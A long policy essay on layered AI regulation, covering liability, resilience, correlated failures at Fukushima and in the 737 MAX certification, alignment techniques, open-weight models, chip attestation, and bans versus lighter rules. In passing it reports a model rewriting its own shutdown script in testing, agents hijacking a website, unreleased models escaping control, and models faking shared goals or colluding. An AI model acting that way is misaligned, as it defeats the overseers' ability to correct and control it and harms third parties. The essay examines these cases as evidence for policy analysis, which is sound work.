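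The scheme's exemptions are meant to steer developers towards safer designs. Only ordinary fault-based liability would apply to AI that is weak, narrow or passive, to AI with a guarantee of safety, and to models below a compute threshold at least ten times lower than Aguirre's caps. Developers could claim most of these exemptions with a safety case approved by an agency or an accredited auditor. The compute exemption would require only credible estimates. It may be too generous, because a threshold at a tenth of Aguirre's training cap could exempt most of the Claude models of 2026.

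The SAFE AI Act takes a simpler approach. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would seem to cover a break-in by an AI agent. In Europe, the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive left gaps that lawmakers now want to fill. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate that is partly about who should be responsible for harm during testing.

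Liability works worst for the largest disasters, because nobody can collect more than a company and its insurers have. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets and insurance runs a 1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The public's expected loss is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected payment is only $500 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $2 billion a year would be well worth it for the public, even though the company would lose money by paying for it. The personal penalties Aguirre proposes help, since an executive may fear prison even when the company is already bankrupt, but they can't be enforced if the catastrophe closes the courts.

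Heavy liability can also undermine incident reporting. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe that blame encourages people to prevent risks but also to hide them, and hiding a risk can make it worse. One remedy is to state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the European Commission has done for serious incidents, according to act legal. A company may still expect its report to help anyone who later sues it.

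### Resilience, and the harms that would outrun it

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say they want institutions to reform. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the abilities themselves. If they are right about the pace, society has some time to strengthen itself.

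Resilience is also the only layer that does not depend on anyone knowing which model is dangerous. A hospital that can restore its records from an offline copy can recover from an attack whether the attacker used a licensed model, a stolen one or a small one that no threshold covers. Resilience is therefore especially valuable against the misuse of models with published weights, where reporting duties and shutdown orders do least.

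The objection is that some harms would move too fast or spread too far for later layers to contain. Suppose an engineered infection doubled every three days and a vaccine took 100 days to produce. Unchecked, one case would become more than eight billion by then. But if better ventilation and stocks of masks stretched the doubling time to six days, there would be about 100,000 cases after 100 days, and the vaccine would arrive in time for nearly everyone. The objection is therefore strongest for harms that no preparation can slow.

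Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write that a harm might get past the later layers if it is huge from the start, grows in a single step, goes unrecognised for a long time, or makes it harder for people to cooperate. They also discuss a speculative case in which an AI system deliberately kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. Such a system could anticipate survivors' plans and work against them. Their rule is that money should go where it can still halve the risk, so with an adversary like that, most of it would have to go to prevention.

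## Why layers fail together

A shutdown order or disaster plan helps only if whatever defeated the earlier safeguards hasn't disabled it too. For example, one flood at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant disabled several backup power supplies. Similarly, most stages of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification relied on the manufacturer's own analysis.

### The flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three reactors then running shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling. Emergency diesel generators started as planned.

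The tsunami arrived about fifty minutes later. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan's *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 2* puts its height at more than 15 metres, far above what the designers had planned for. Water filled the basements where most of the generators stood and wrecked the seawater pumps that carried heat away. Two newer, air-cooled generators survived above ground in a separate building, but their switchgear was in a basement, so they could not deliver power. The flood also knocked out the batteries at reactors 1 and 2. Reactor 3's batteries ran down after about a day and a half, and the fuel in all three reactors melted.

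Only one of the plant's thirteen emergency generators kept supplying power, and it saved reactors 5 and 6. It was air-cooled and stood on slightly higher ground, and its switchgear stayed dry. The two stranded generators had looked almost as independent, and an inspector would have had to trace the cables to find the weakness they shared with the rest.

AESJ describes the tsunami as something no one had anticipated. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament disagreed in 2012 and called the accident "profoundly manmade". It found that the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. Regulators had also told operators that they need not plan for a long blackout, because one was unlikely and other measures were in place, and then asked the operators to write the justification for this decision.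 The safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

Japan replaced that agency in 2012 with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry. New rules in 2013 required stronger protection against tsunamis and made measures for severe accidents compulsory, at both existing and new plants. According to the extracts in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the IAEA concluded that defence in depth was still valid, but that the layers all needed enough independence, diversity and protection to keep one hazard from threatening every layer at once.

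The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), which reviewed the decade after the disaster, criticised "homework style" regulation, in which the regulator sets tasks and treats a pass as proof of safety. It contrasted this with American nuclear rules that set an objective, such as preventing harm to residents, and let the operator choose how to meet it. An AI law with a fixed list of tests could easily lead regulators to treat a pass as proof of safety in the same way. But if the company chooses the method, somebody else has to be able to judge whether it works, and nobody outside Boeing was well placed to do that when the 737 MAX was certified.

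### What Boeing told its regulator

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. The early version could move the stabiliser on the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software act at lower speeds. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors.

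Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of MCAS and correct it within seconds. It therefore rated such a failure as less than catastrophic, which made a single sensor acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. A 2019 review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA had also agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

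On 29 October 2018 a miscalibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 sent a false reading. In response, the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. Another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 157.

The aircraft had passed a safety analysis, a company review and an official certification, and trained pilots were supposed to catch whatever those missed. But all three checks relied on Boeing's estimate of how pilots would react, and before the first crash the pilots did not know the software existed. Commercial pressure may also have weakened the reviews. A House of Representatives investigation cited a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

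In December 2020, Congress changed the law to require manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must now check assumptions about pilots' behaviour itself before it delegates approval of a critical new feature. An assumption of this kind had caused every stage to fail. Boeing's staff can still do much of the certification, but nobody may pressure the employees who act for the FAA.

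### When an added safeguard does harm

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards could make the sites less secure. His article is about guards, so the AI examples below are inferences from it.

An added component can introduce a fault that defeats all the other components. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* illustrates this with aircraft engines. A fourth engine makes it less likely that all the engines stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the aircraft. Similarly, each guard added to protect against terrorists might be working for them.

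Giving every outside evaluator a copy of an AI model's weights would increase the risk of theft. Suppose that each organisation holding the weights has an independent 2% chance each year of having them stolen. If only the developer has them, the yearly risk is 2%. If four evaluators also have them, it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. Evaluators could avoid this by testing the model on the developer's computers, but they would then depend more on the developer.

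People also do less when they expect others to act. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that the error survived partly because there were so many reviewers. An AI company's auditor might skip a hacking test because a government laboratory usually runs one, while the laboratory assumes that the auditor has done it. A regulator could reduce this risk by making one named body responsible for each test.

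Sagan's remaining reason is that people take greater risks when they feel well protected. A company with filters, a licence and an outside monitor might release a model it would otherwise have held back. Japan's regulators made a similar mistake when they cited other measures as a reason not to plan for a long blackout.

The harm from these effects depends on their size, which Sagan had to assume. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) shows how much the result changes with that assumption. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a percentage of what remains. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if the guards are otherwise independent.

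| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each takes off 15% of what remains | Each takes off 5% of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The first column gives a reason not to hire a third guard, while the last gives a reason to hire several. Bunn also points out that a larger force can do things a small one can't, such as never leaving one person alone with a critical task. He wanted to settle the question with mock attacks on real sites. An AI regulator could run a similar trial by hiding a dangerous ability in a model and seeing whether larger review teams find it more often.

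Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's effects. Infiltration alone made security fall as the number of guards grew. Shirking wasted guards and made the infiltration problem worse, but did not reduce security by itself. Greater risk-taking used up the safety margin without directly reducing security. Security recovered when managers' capacity to supervise grew along with the guard force. The simulation rests on assumed numbers, but its remedy is sensible for AI. A government that licenses twenty private evaluators will need enough staff to check their work.

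### Alignment techniques with the same weak points

Rules on frontier models often rely on technical safeguards inside the company. A developer's safety case, for example, may cite several alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model behave as intended. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai asked in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether such techniques tend to fail in the same conditions. They ran no experiments. They chose seven techniques and seven conditions, and judged from published research and their own reasoning whether each condition gave each technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The conditions were:

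- companies will not accept the technique's cost, including any loss of performance
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
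- good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards those they prefer | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
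| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

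Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest to add to current models. Every condition that may defeat human feedback may also defeat the other two, so a company that uses all three has much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, since the only weak point they share in the table is that behaviour may not carry over to new situations. But Dung and Mai knew of no leading general model trained with debate, and it is unclear whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weak points, but they would sacrifice so much performance or require so much human labour that companies are unlikely to choose them.

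The counts are rough. For instance, Dung and Mai's table lists iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from two to four. Two techniques that share a condition also won't necessarily fail on the same models, because the condition may make each technique only slightly less reliable. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its method is more useful than its counts.

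Licensing officials could adopt the method by going through the failure conditions and asking which safeguard would still work in each. A law that requires only "several safeguards" would allow three that share five weak points. If a model has learned to pretend to be safe, all three of the common training methods may fail. This may also mislead the testers, so the licence could fail along with the training methods. Cutting the model's access to outside networks would still limit the damage, because that does not depend on the model's intentions.

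Dung and Mai left monitoring, evaluations and governance out of their comparison, but thought they were promising additions because they work so differently from the techniques compared. Regulation can also weaken one of the seven conditions, companies' reluctance to pay for an expensive technique, by making every company pay for it.

### Evidence from one company

A threshold, a capability limit and a licence may all depend on the same developer's records. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for its main training run and another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, but mistakenly leaves the second figure out of its total. Its reported total is then below California's threshold, although the true total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is above it. If the company has never trained a larger model, the omission takes it outside the state's rules for frontier developers.

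A second auditor who adds up the company's figures would probably repeat the mistake. Rental invoices or power records would be better evidence, because they would show 50% more computation than the company had declared. They are also independent, since they come from people who had no part in the company's calculation. An inspection adds independent evidence too, if the inspectors decide which logs to open and which staff to interview. If the company arranges the visit and selects the documents, the inspectors learn little more than they would from a written report.

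Shared test results create a similar dependence between layers. Officials may use one set of results to decide whether a model breaks a capability limit, whether to license it, and whether there is any reason for an emergency order. Adding a separate evaluator, the usual remedy, does little to reduce this dependence if the evaluator runs the same tests under the same conditions.

A model's test results can depend heavily on the test conditions. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails, but in only 12% with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Two evaluators who tested the model only with guardrails might agree closely on 12% and still not know how it would behave once people ran it without them. A regulator would learn more by having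 one of them test the model without guardrails, or by asking the second to examine the model's internal workings or records of real use. The regulator should also choose and pay the evaluators itself.

### One regulator under political pressure

Even good evidence achieves little if the regulator cannot act on it. ControlAI's plan would give most of the important decisions to a national regulator and expects politicians not to interfere. That is a lot to expect of any government, especially China's, where regulators answer to the Communist Party and the state. They can come under pressure from the central government, local officials and favoured companies. Officials who want growth and prestige for their region might help a leading local laboratory manage or delay its inspections.

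During China's clean-air campaign, which began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed only when the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed local officials. Similar teams could stop local officials from undermining AI rules, but they would be no more independent of the national leadership than the regulator is. If Beijing decided that winning the AI race mattered more than the rules, the regulator and the inspection teams would probably both go along with it.

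China's civil nuclear industry is a more realistic model than a regulator free of politics. IAEA inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that remain under party-led ministries. The inspectors do not depend on Chinese officials for their careers, so they are a different kind of check, but they can work only while the government lets them in.

Japan's nuclear safety agency sat inside the ministry that promoted the industry. In the United States, several current bills would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss. A second federal office under the same secretary would add expertise but not much independence. A state attorney general is a more independent check because they answer to different voters.

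The 737 MAX provides some evidence that separate authorities help. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the European Union on 12 March, while the United States waited until 13 March. Foreign authorities had relied heavily on the FAA when they first accepted the aircraft, so their approvals had added little protection, but they became a separate layer once they judged the danger for themselves.

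### Open models from abroad

One country's layers can all work as intended and still leave it exposed to models from another. Suppose that 100 people want to use AI for a cyberattack, and that a licensed domestic model refuses to help 90 of them. If 60 of those 90 can download an equally capable foreign model, which the licence doesn't cover and which they can run without filters, 70 of the 100 get the help they want.

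Khawam and Hall both wrote about this gap in September 2026. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* explains that export controls on published weights work only at certain chokepoints. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* links the growing popularity of Chinese models to the limits of safeguards that a developer has to operate.

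Users can also remove a model's built-in safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They did this to an open model and, through the developer's own service, to a closed one. Gomes takes this as a sign that restricting open models misses the main weakness. But a company that hosts a closed model can inspect the examples and refuse to train on them, which nobody can do for a copy on a private computer.

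Gomes also argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and private copies, which no one is monitoring. There is good evidence of evasion. For example, US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced chips between October 2024 and May 2025. But restrictions may still reduce misuse overall, as in the illustration, where 30 of the 100 people still got no help.

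The remedy depends partly on what China does. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and control. Some observers took the call for openness as a promise of unlimited open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals. Policy analysts quoted by Shen (2026) in the South China Morning Post article *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* expected that rules might tighten as Chinese models approached the frontier.

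Under a policy DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026, approval to offer a model online no longer counts as approval to publish its weights, ChinaTechNews reports. Separate approval makes sense because filters protect only the online version, but the company makes both decisions. It will also compare each model it considers publishing with the strongest one already available to download. If that comparison lets it publish anything no more dangerous than what is already available, one reckless release by any developer would lower the standard for DeepSeek too.

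An agreement between the United States and China could cover a large share of new AI training. Gomes cites 2025 estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity in large clusters and China about 15%. Inspectors from the two rivals would provide good independent checks, since neither country wants to overlook the other's violations. These checks would be weakest for anything both governments want to exempt, such as military projects. China would also have less reason to stay in the agreement once it could make enough advanced chips for itself, because a threat to cut off its supply would lose its force.

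### Verification built into chips

Gomes proposes building part of the defence into the hardware. Under a system called attestation, a chip produces a signed record of its work, which an outsider can check. Work without such a record could use only a limited amount of computing power. The proposal adds rules on releases, audits and legal liability, because no single layer covers every threat.

Hardware records would give regulators evidence that does not depend on a developer's honesty, and chips could produce the same kind of record in every country, so these records would add more independence than another audit. However, they would do little to stop people from removing safeguards. Training a model on ten examples takes so little computing power that any practical limit would allow it, and people can run small models on ordinary computers that lack the necessary hardware features. Many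 older chips in data centres lack them too.

A system that relied on records signed by AI chips would also add a common cause of failure. If most of the world's AI chips used one design, a single flaw or a stolen signing key could let companies forge records in thousands of data centres at once and deceive every country that relied on them. Regulators would therefore still need electricity records and inspectors' visits, which a stolen key would not affect.

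## Whether several layers are better than one strong rule or lighter regulation

Some critics of layered regulation think no combination of imperfect safeguards could contain an AI system far more capable than people, so they prefer one clear prohibition. Others think that transparency and penalties after the fact are enough, and that each added duty slows useful work. Supporters reply that nobody yet knows which control works, so relying on only one would be reckless.

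### A single prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Their pessimism suggests an argument against layers. People design each safeguard against failures they can imagine, but a system much cleverer than its designers could look for a way past all the safeguards together. Its ability would be a common cause of failure that extra layers could not remove. If it escaped, people might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

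Suppose five safeguards each stop nine in ten escape attempts by ordinary models. If they fail independently, one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. But if there is a 5% chance that a new system can get past all five, the risk of building it is at least 5%, however well the safeguards performed against weaker models.

This is a good argument against relying on containment, but a ban needs layers too. Lawmakers have to define what they are banning, and the institute's own draft treaty relies on compute ceilings, which are thresholds. Someone also has to check for violations. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years despite an international ban, and Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, blames the lack of effective verification.

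If a secret AI project needs three years and inspectors have a 40% chance of finding it each year, the chance that it stays hidden is 0.6³, or about 22%. If protected whistleblowers independently provide a 30% chance of discovery each year, that falls to (0.6 × 0.7)³, or about 7%. A country could also expel the inspectors, so Carlsmith discusses cyberattacks or physical strikes on its data centres as a backstop, though these would risk war.

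He also wants a procedure for approving further development once it is safe enough, which would turn the ban into something close to licensing. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the layers around a ban only have to stop people, not a superintelligence that is already running. That is a strong reason to put most of the protection in place before such a system exists, but several kinds of protection are still needed.

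### Building the brakes

Carlsmith argues that governments should at least be able to restrain AI development, because a society that cannot slow down has no way to survive if making AI safe takes longer than making it powerful. He also thinks people are too quick to assume that rival countries would never agree to hold back.

In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%. A country that expects its rival to race therefore has a reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so a country that cares enough about survival would also hold back. The figures are invented, and the argument fails if one government does not believe in the danger. Inspection still matters in this example because each country has to be confident that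 the other is holding back.

That confidence would be hard to sustain for long. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader had stopped. He thinks controls on compute could work for at least a few years, but doubts they could last for decades. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use the time to make people more intelligent, which Carlsmith expects would take more than a decade. Their plan therefore relies on a ban at the stage when enforcement would be weakest.

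Severe controls also create risks. Governments would need surveillance to be sure that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, and Carlsmith finds that surveillance much scarier than inspecting data centres. Uranium is easier to control, because inspectors can track it without watching what people do with their electricity. AI chips are general-purpose machines, so closely monitoring how people use them would expose much lawful work. Whoever ran such a system could abuse it, and a future government might use it to entrench itself.

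Carlsmith worries less about this inside one country, where a regulator can approve AI models without owning any, as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. A neutral examiner is hard to find between rival countries. An American company's safety case might contain its most valuable secrets, and American officials would expect a Chinese member of an international panel to pass them on. Governments could avoid the problem by merging their projects or letting one country dominate, but either would concentrate power.

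Even a perfectly enforced ban would have a downside if safe superintelligence could cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith assumes that the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year and that humanity has a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. As a rough rule, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk from waiting.

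Suppose safety research cuts the risk by two percentage points in the first year, and the reduction halves each year after that. Five years of delay would be worthwhile for the sake of humanity's survival, since even the fifth year would cut the risk by 0.125 points. But if only the survival of people alive today counts, the delay should end after two years, because the third year's reduction of 0.5 points would be too small to justify waiting. This is a reason to doubt any ban that would end only once someone could prove AI safe.

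### Lighter regulation

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a prominent advocate of "permissionless innovation". *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes this approach as limiting government to enforcing existing laws and helping industry regulate itself, for example through voluntary standards. Under a slightly stricter version, companies would also have to publish what they know about risks, and courts would deal with any harm.

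One argument for lighter regulation is that officials are bad at predicting technology. In 1992 Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Another argument is that officials can misuse the power to block a model's release. Juan Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* for the Cato Institute, expects that giving an agency this power would lead to regulatory capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty. He considers retaliation a particular danger for AI because models can produce political and artistic expression.

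In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a framework with several layers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards, government and outside groups would test models continuously, independent auditors would check compliance, and developers would report safety incidents, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Her staff had not decided how to enforce the framework.

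Cato responded two days later with *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), in which Londoño accepted that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, provided it was a single statute overriding state laws. He called a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". In July he had asked Congress for clear criteria that would apply only to significant risks. His position therefore leaves room for some binding federal rules, but not for approval before every release.

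A coalition of twenty organisations had already argued that transparency was not enough. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. OpenAI's weeks-long silence about its agents hijacking a German website supports this complaint.

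ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) adds that disclosure is of little use if only the laboratories can tell whether the tests still measure what the most advanced models can do. Transparency then depends on a second layer, in which an outsider can check the tests. Penalties after the fact are also limited, because a court cannot undo a pandemic or collect more money than a company has.

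### What accumulated rules cost

Privacy law offers some evidence on what overlapping rules cost. More than twenty American states have passed comprehensive privacy laws, and Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) argues that the differences between them raise costs, especially for small firms. Suppose complying with each of twenty laws costs $400,000 a year, whatever a company's size. The $8 million total would be 16% of annual revenue for a firm that earns $50 million, but 0.016% for one that earns $50 billion.

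The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The high price of regulating AI* says that several studies, which it does not name, link Europe's data protection regulation to fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. That regulation largely replaced separate national laws, so if the studies are right, they show that one demanding law can have these effects. They do not show that several overlapping laws are worse.

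Nuclear power is a more uncomfortable example, since it made defence in depth famous. Winter and Bullock think that overregulation made it too expensive and probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. They do not say how much of the expense came from layered safety rather than other rules. But a safeguard can do harm if it pushes people towards something more dangerous.

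This evidence applies only partly to frontier AI. The main state laws reserve their heaviest duties for large companies, so they spare most of the small firms that struggle with privacy rules. The burden of accumulated rules can also be a reason to redesign regulation rather than reduce it. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare applying old laws to new technology with patching software hastily, which makes every later change harder. They want Congress to rebuild the system around a new expert agency.

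Each extra veto can also stop a harmless model by mistake. Suppose any of several independent reviewers can block a release, and each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones.

| Reviewers with a veto | Dangerous models released | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 23% |

If ten in every thousand models are dangerous, the second reviewer blocks about 29 more harmless models for each dangerous release it prevents, and the third blocks about 140 more. If each wrongful block costs $20 million, preventing one dangerous release costs about $590 million with the second reviewer and $2.8 billion with the third. If a dangerous release would do $1 billion of damage, only the second reviewer is worth adding. Both are worth adding if it would do $100 billion. The case for lighter regulation is therefore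 strong when the possible harm is modest, and much weaker when the possible harm is a pandemic.

### Not knowing which control works

Bengio and colleagues, who hold the third position, recommend layering partly because new abilities can appear unpredictably, researchers understand little of how models work inside, and tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards.

Suppose one of two controls stops 90% of dangerous models and the other stops none, but officials cannot tell which is which. If they choose one at random, 55% of dangerous models get through on average. If they use both, 10% do. Even if the budget forces them to run both at reduced strength, and the effective one then stops only 60%, fewer dangerous models get through (40%) than if officials choose one at random.

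This gain requires at least one of the two controls to work, and Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that either works against a superintelligence. The controls don't have to fail independently, since only one of them works. Officials also pay for the useless control, possibly for years. Darapaneni and colleagues complain that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and a regulator that never measures how much each layer helps will not know which one to drop.

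Winter and Bullock instead conclude from the same uncertainty that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend almost without limit on expertise, access to information and flexible legal powers, so that officials can respond competently to whatever happens. They think rules written now may be wrong and hard to remove. They also concede that starting once the danger is obvious would be too late, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years.

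Their plan is attractive if officials will recognise the danger in time and politicians will then let them act. Modest duties now would provide protection if either assumption proved wrong. Reporting and outside testing fit both approaches, since they give officials the information they would need later.

### Several authorities watching the same company

The classic defence of duplication in government is a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau. He begins with an emergency landing in which the pilot of his airliner compensated for a damaged rudder by using other features of the aircraft. Landau called a commercial airliner "a very redundant system" and thought this explained its reliability. A passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) applies the idea to organisations, which can be more reliable than any of their parts if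 they contain enough spare capacity. Landau wrote that reliability rises geometrically as redundancy rises arithmetically.

The product rule applies here too, but only if the layers fail independently. Landau's pilot had a different way of steering, whereas if two AI regulators both rely on a company's own tests, the same flaw in those tests can mislead both.

Unlike aircraft parts, agencies also react to one another. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) criticised earlier work for treating each agency's behaviour as fixed. In his model, agencies choose how hard to work and may want different policies from the politicians who set them up. Each agency may leave the work to another, much like the guards in Sagan's argument.

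Much duplication is also accidental. Doran, in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011), traces it to congressional committees that create programmes to protect their own territory. When he wrote, more than a dozen federal agencies shared responsibility for food safety. Critics had partly blamed overlapping and fragmented regulation for the 2008 financial crisis, yet Congress responded in 2010 by adding new agencies. When agencies share responsibility like this, each can plausibly say that another should have caught a problem.

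Overlapping programmes can also conflict. If two welfare programmes each withdraw 50 cents of aid for every extra dollar a family earns, the family gains nothing by earning more, though either rule might be reasonable by itself. An AI company could face a similar conflict if, after an accident, one regulator ordered it to delete a dangerous model and another ordered it to preserve the model as evidence.

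A law can reduce both problems while keeping more than one authority. It can name a lead agency for each task, allow another agency to step in after a deadline, and state whose order prevails in a conflict. One of Cantwell's aides sensibly suggested dividing the testing so that national security experts examine whether a model could help design biological weapons and outside testers examine whether AI agents deceive their operators.

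### Should federal law override the states?

In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against overriding state AI laws, and an attempt to override them through the annual defence bill also failed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*. Supporters have kept trying. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer pointed to more than 1,000 AI-related bills and warned that a confusing patchwork of laws would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

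Most state AI bills never become law, and many deal with matters other than catastrophic risk. Frontier developers face a much smaller patchwork, because the laws in California, New York and Illinois have a lot in common. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice had passed. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the three states also let companies meet some duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards. Overriding these laws would therefore save frontier developers less than the talk of 1,000 bills suggests.

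The same similarity weakens Landau's case for keeping them. A model that falls below California's threshold also falls below New York's, so the second law doesn't cover it either. The states do add separate enforcement. If a federal agency misses 20% of violations and a state attorney general independently catches half of those, only 10% go unpunished. If the attorney general just relies on the federal agency's conclusions, the figure stays close to 20%.

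The best arrangement is probably for a company to send one report to every authority, and for each authority to judge it separately, with states keeping their power to investigate and sue. The coalition letter calls for a federal minimum that states may exceed, which would preserve that power but also allow costly differences between states to grow. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state law on only three functions and left states free to regulate how people use AI. A narrow override like that makes sense where two rules conflict, but a broad one would remove the states' enforcement before anyone knew whether the federal agency was effective.

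### Facts that would change the answer

The choice between these positions depends heavily on how independent the layers are. Regulators could get some evidence of this by deliberately planting a danger and recording which safeguards miss it. If models that get past one safeguard usually get past the rest, and this happens more often as models improve, the case for prohibiting more capable systems becomes stronger. If inspections of computing records keep catching what the tests miss, several layers are worth having.

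The choice also depends on how easily people could reverse the harm. A company can correct a faulty product on its own servers and compensate its customers, so publication and liability may be enough. Irreversible harm, such as a pandemic, calls for protection in advance. If one failure could kill everyone, even a small chance that all the layers fail together may be too high.

The burden each layer imposes is the easiest of these facts to measure. Regulators could start now by recording how long every review takes, how often it blocks a harmless model and which dangers it finds that everyone else had missed. Londoño and Thierer would have the better argument if reviews took ten months and mostly repeated the company's own tests, but a two-week review that regularly found new dangers would be hard to oppose.
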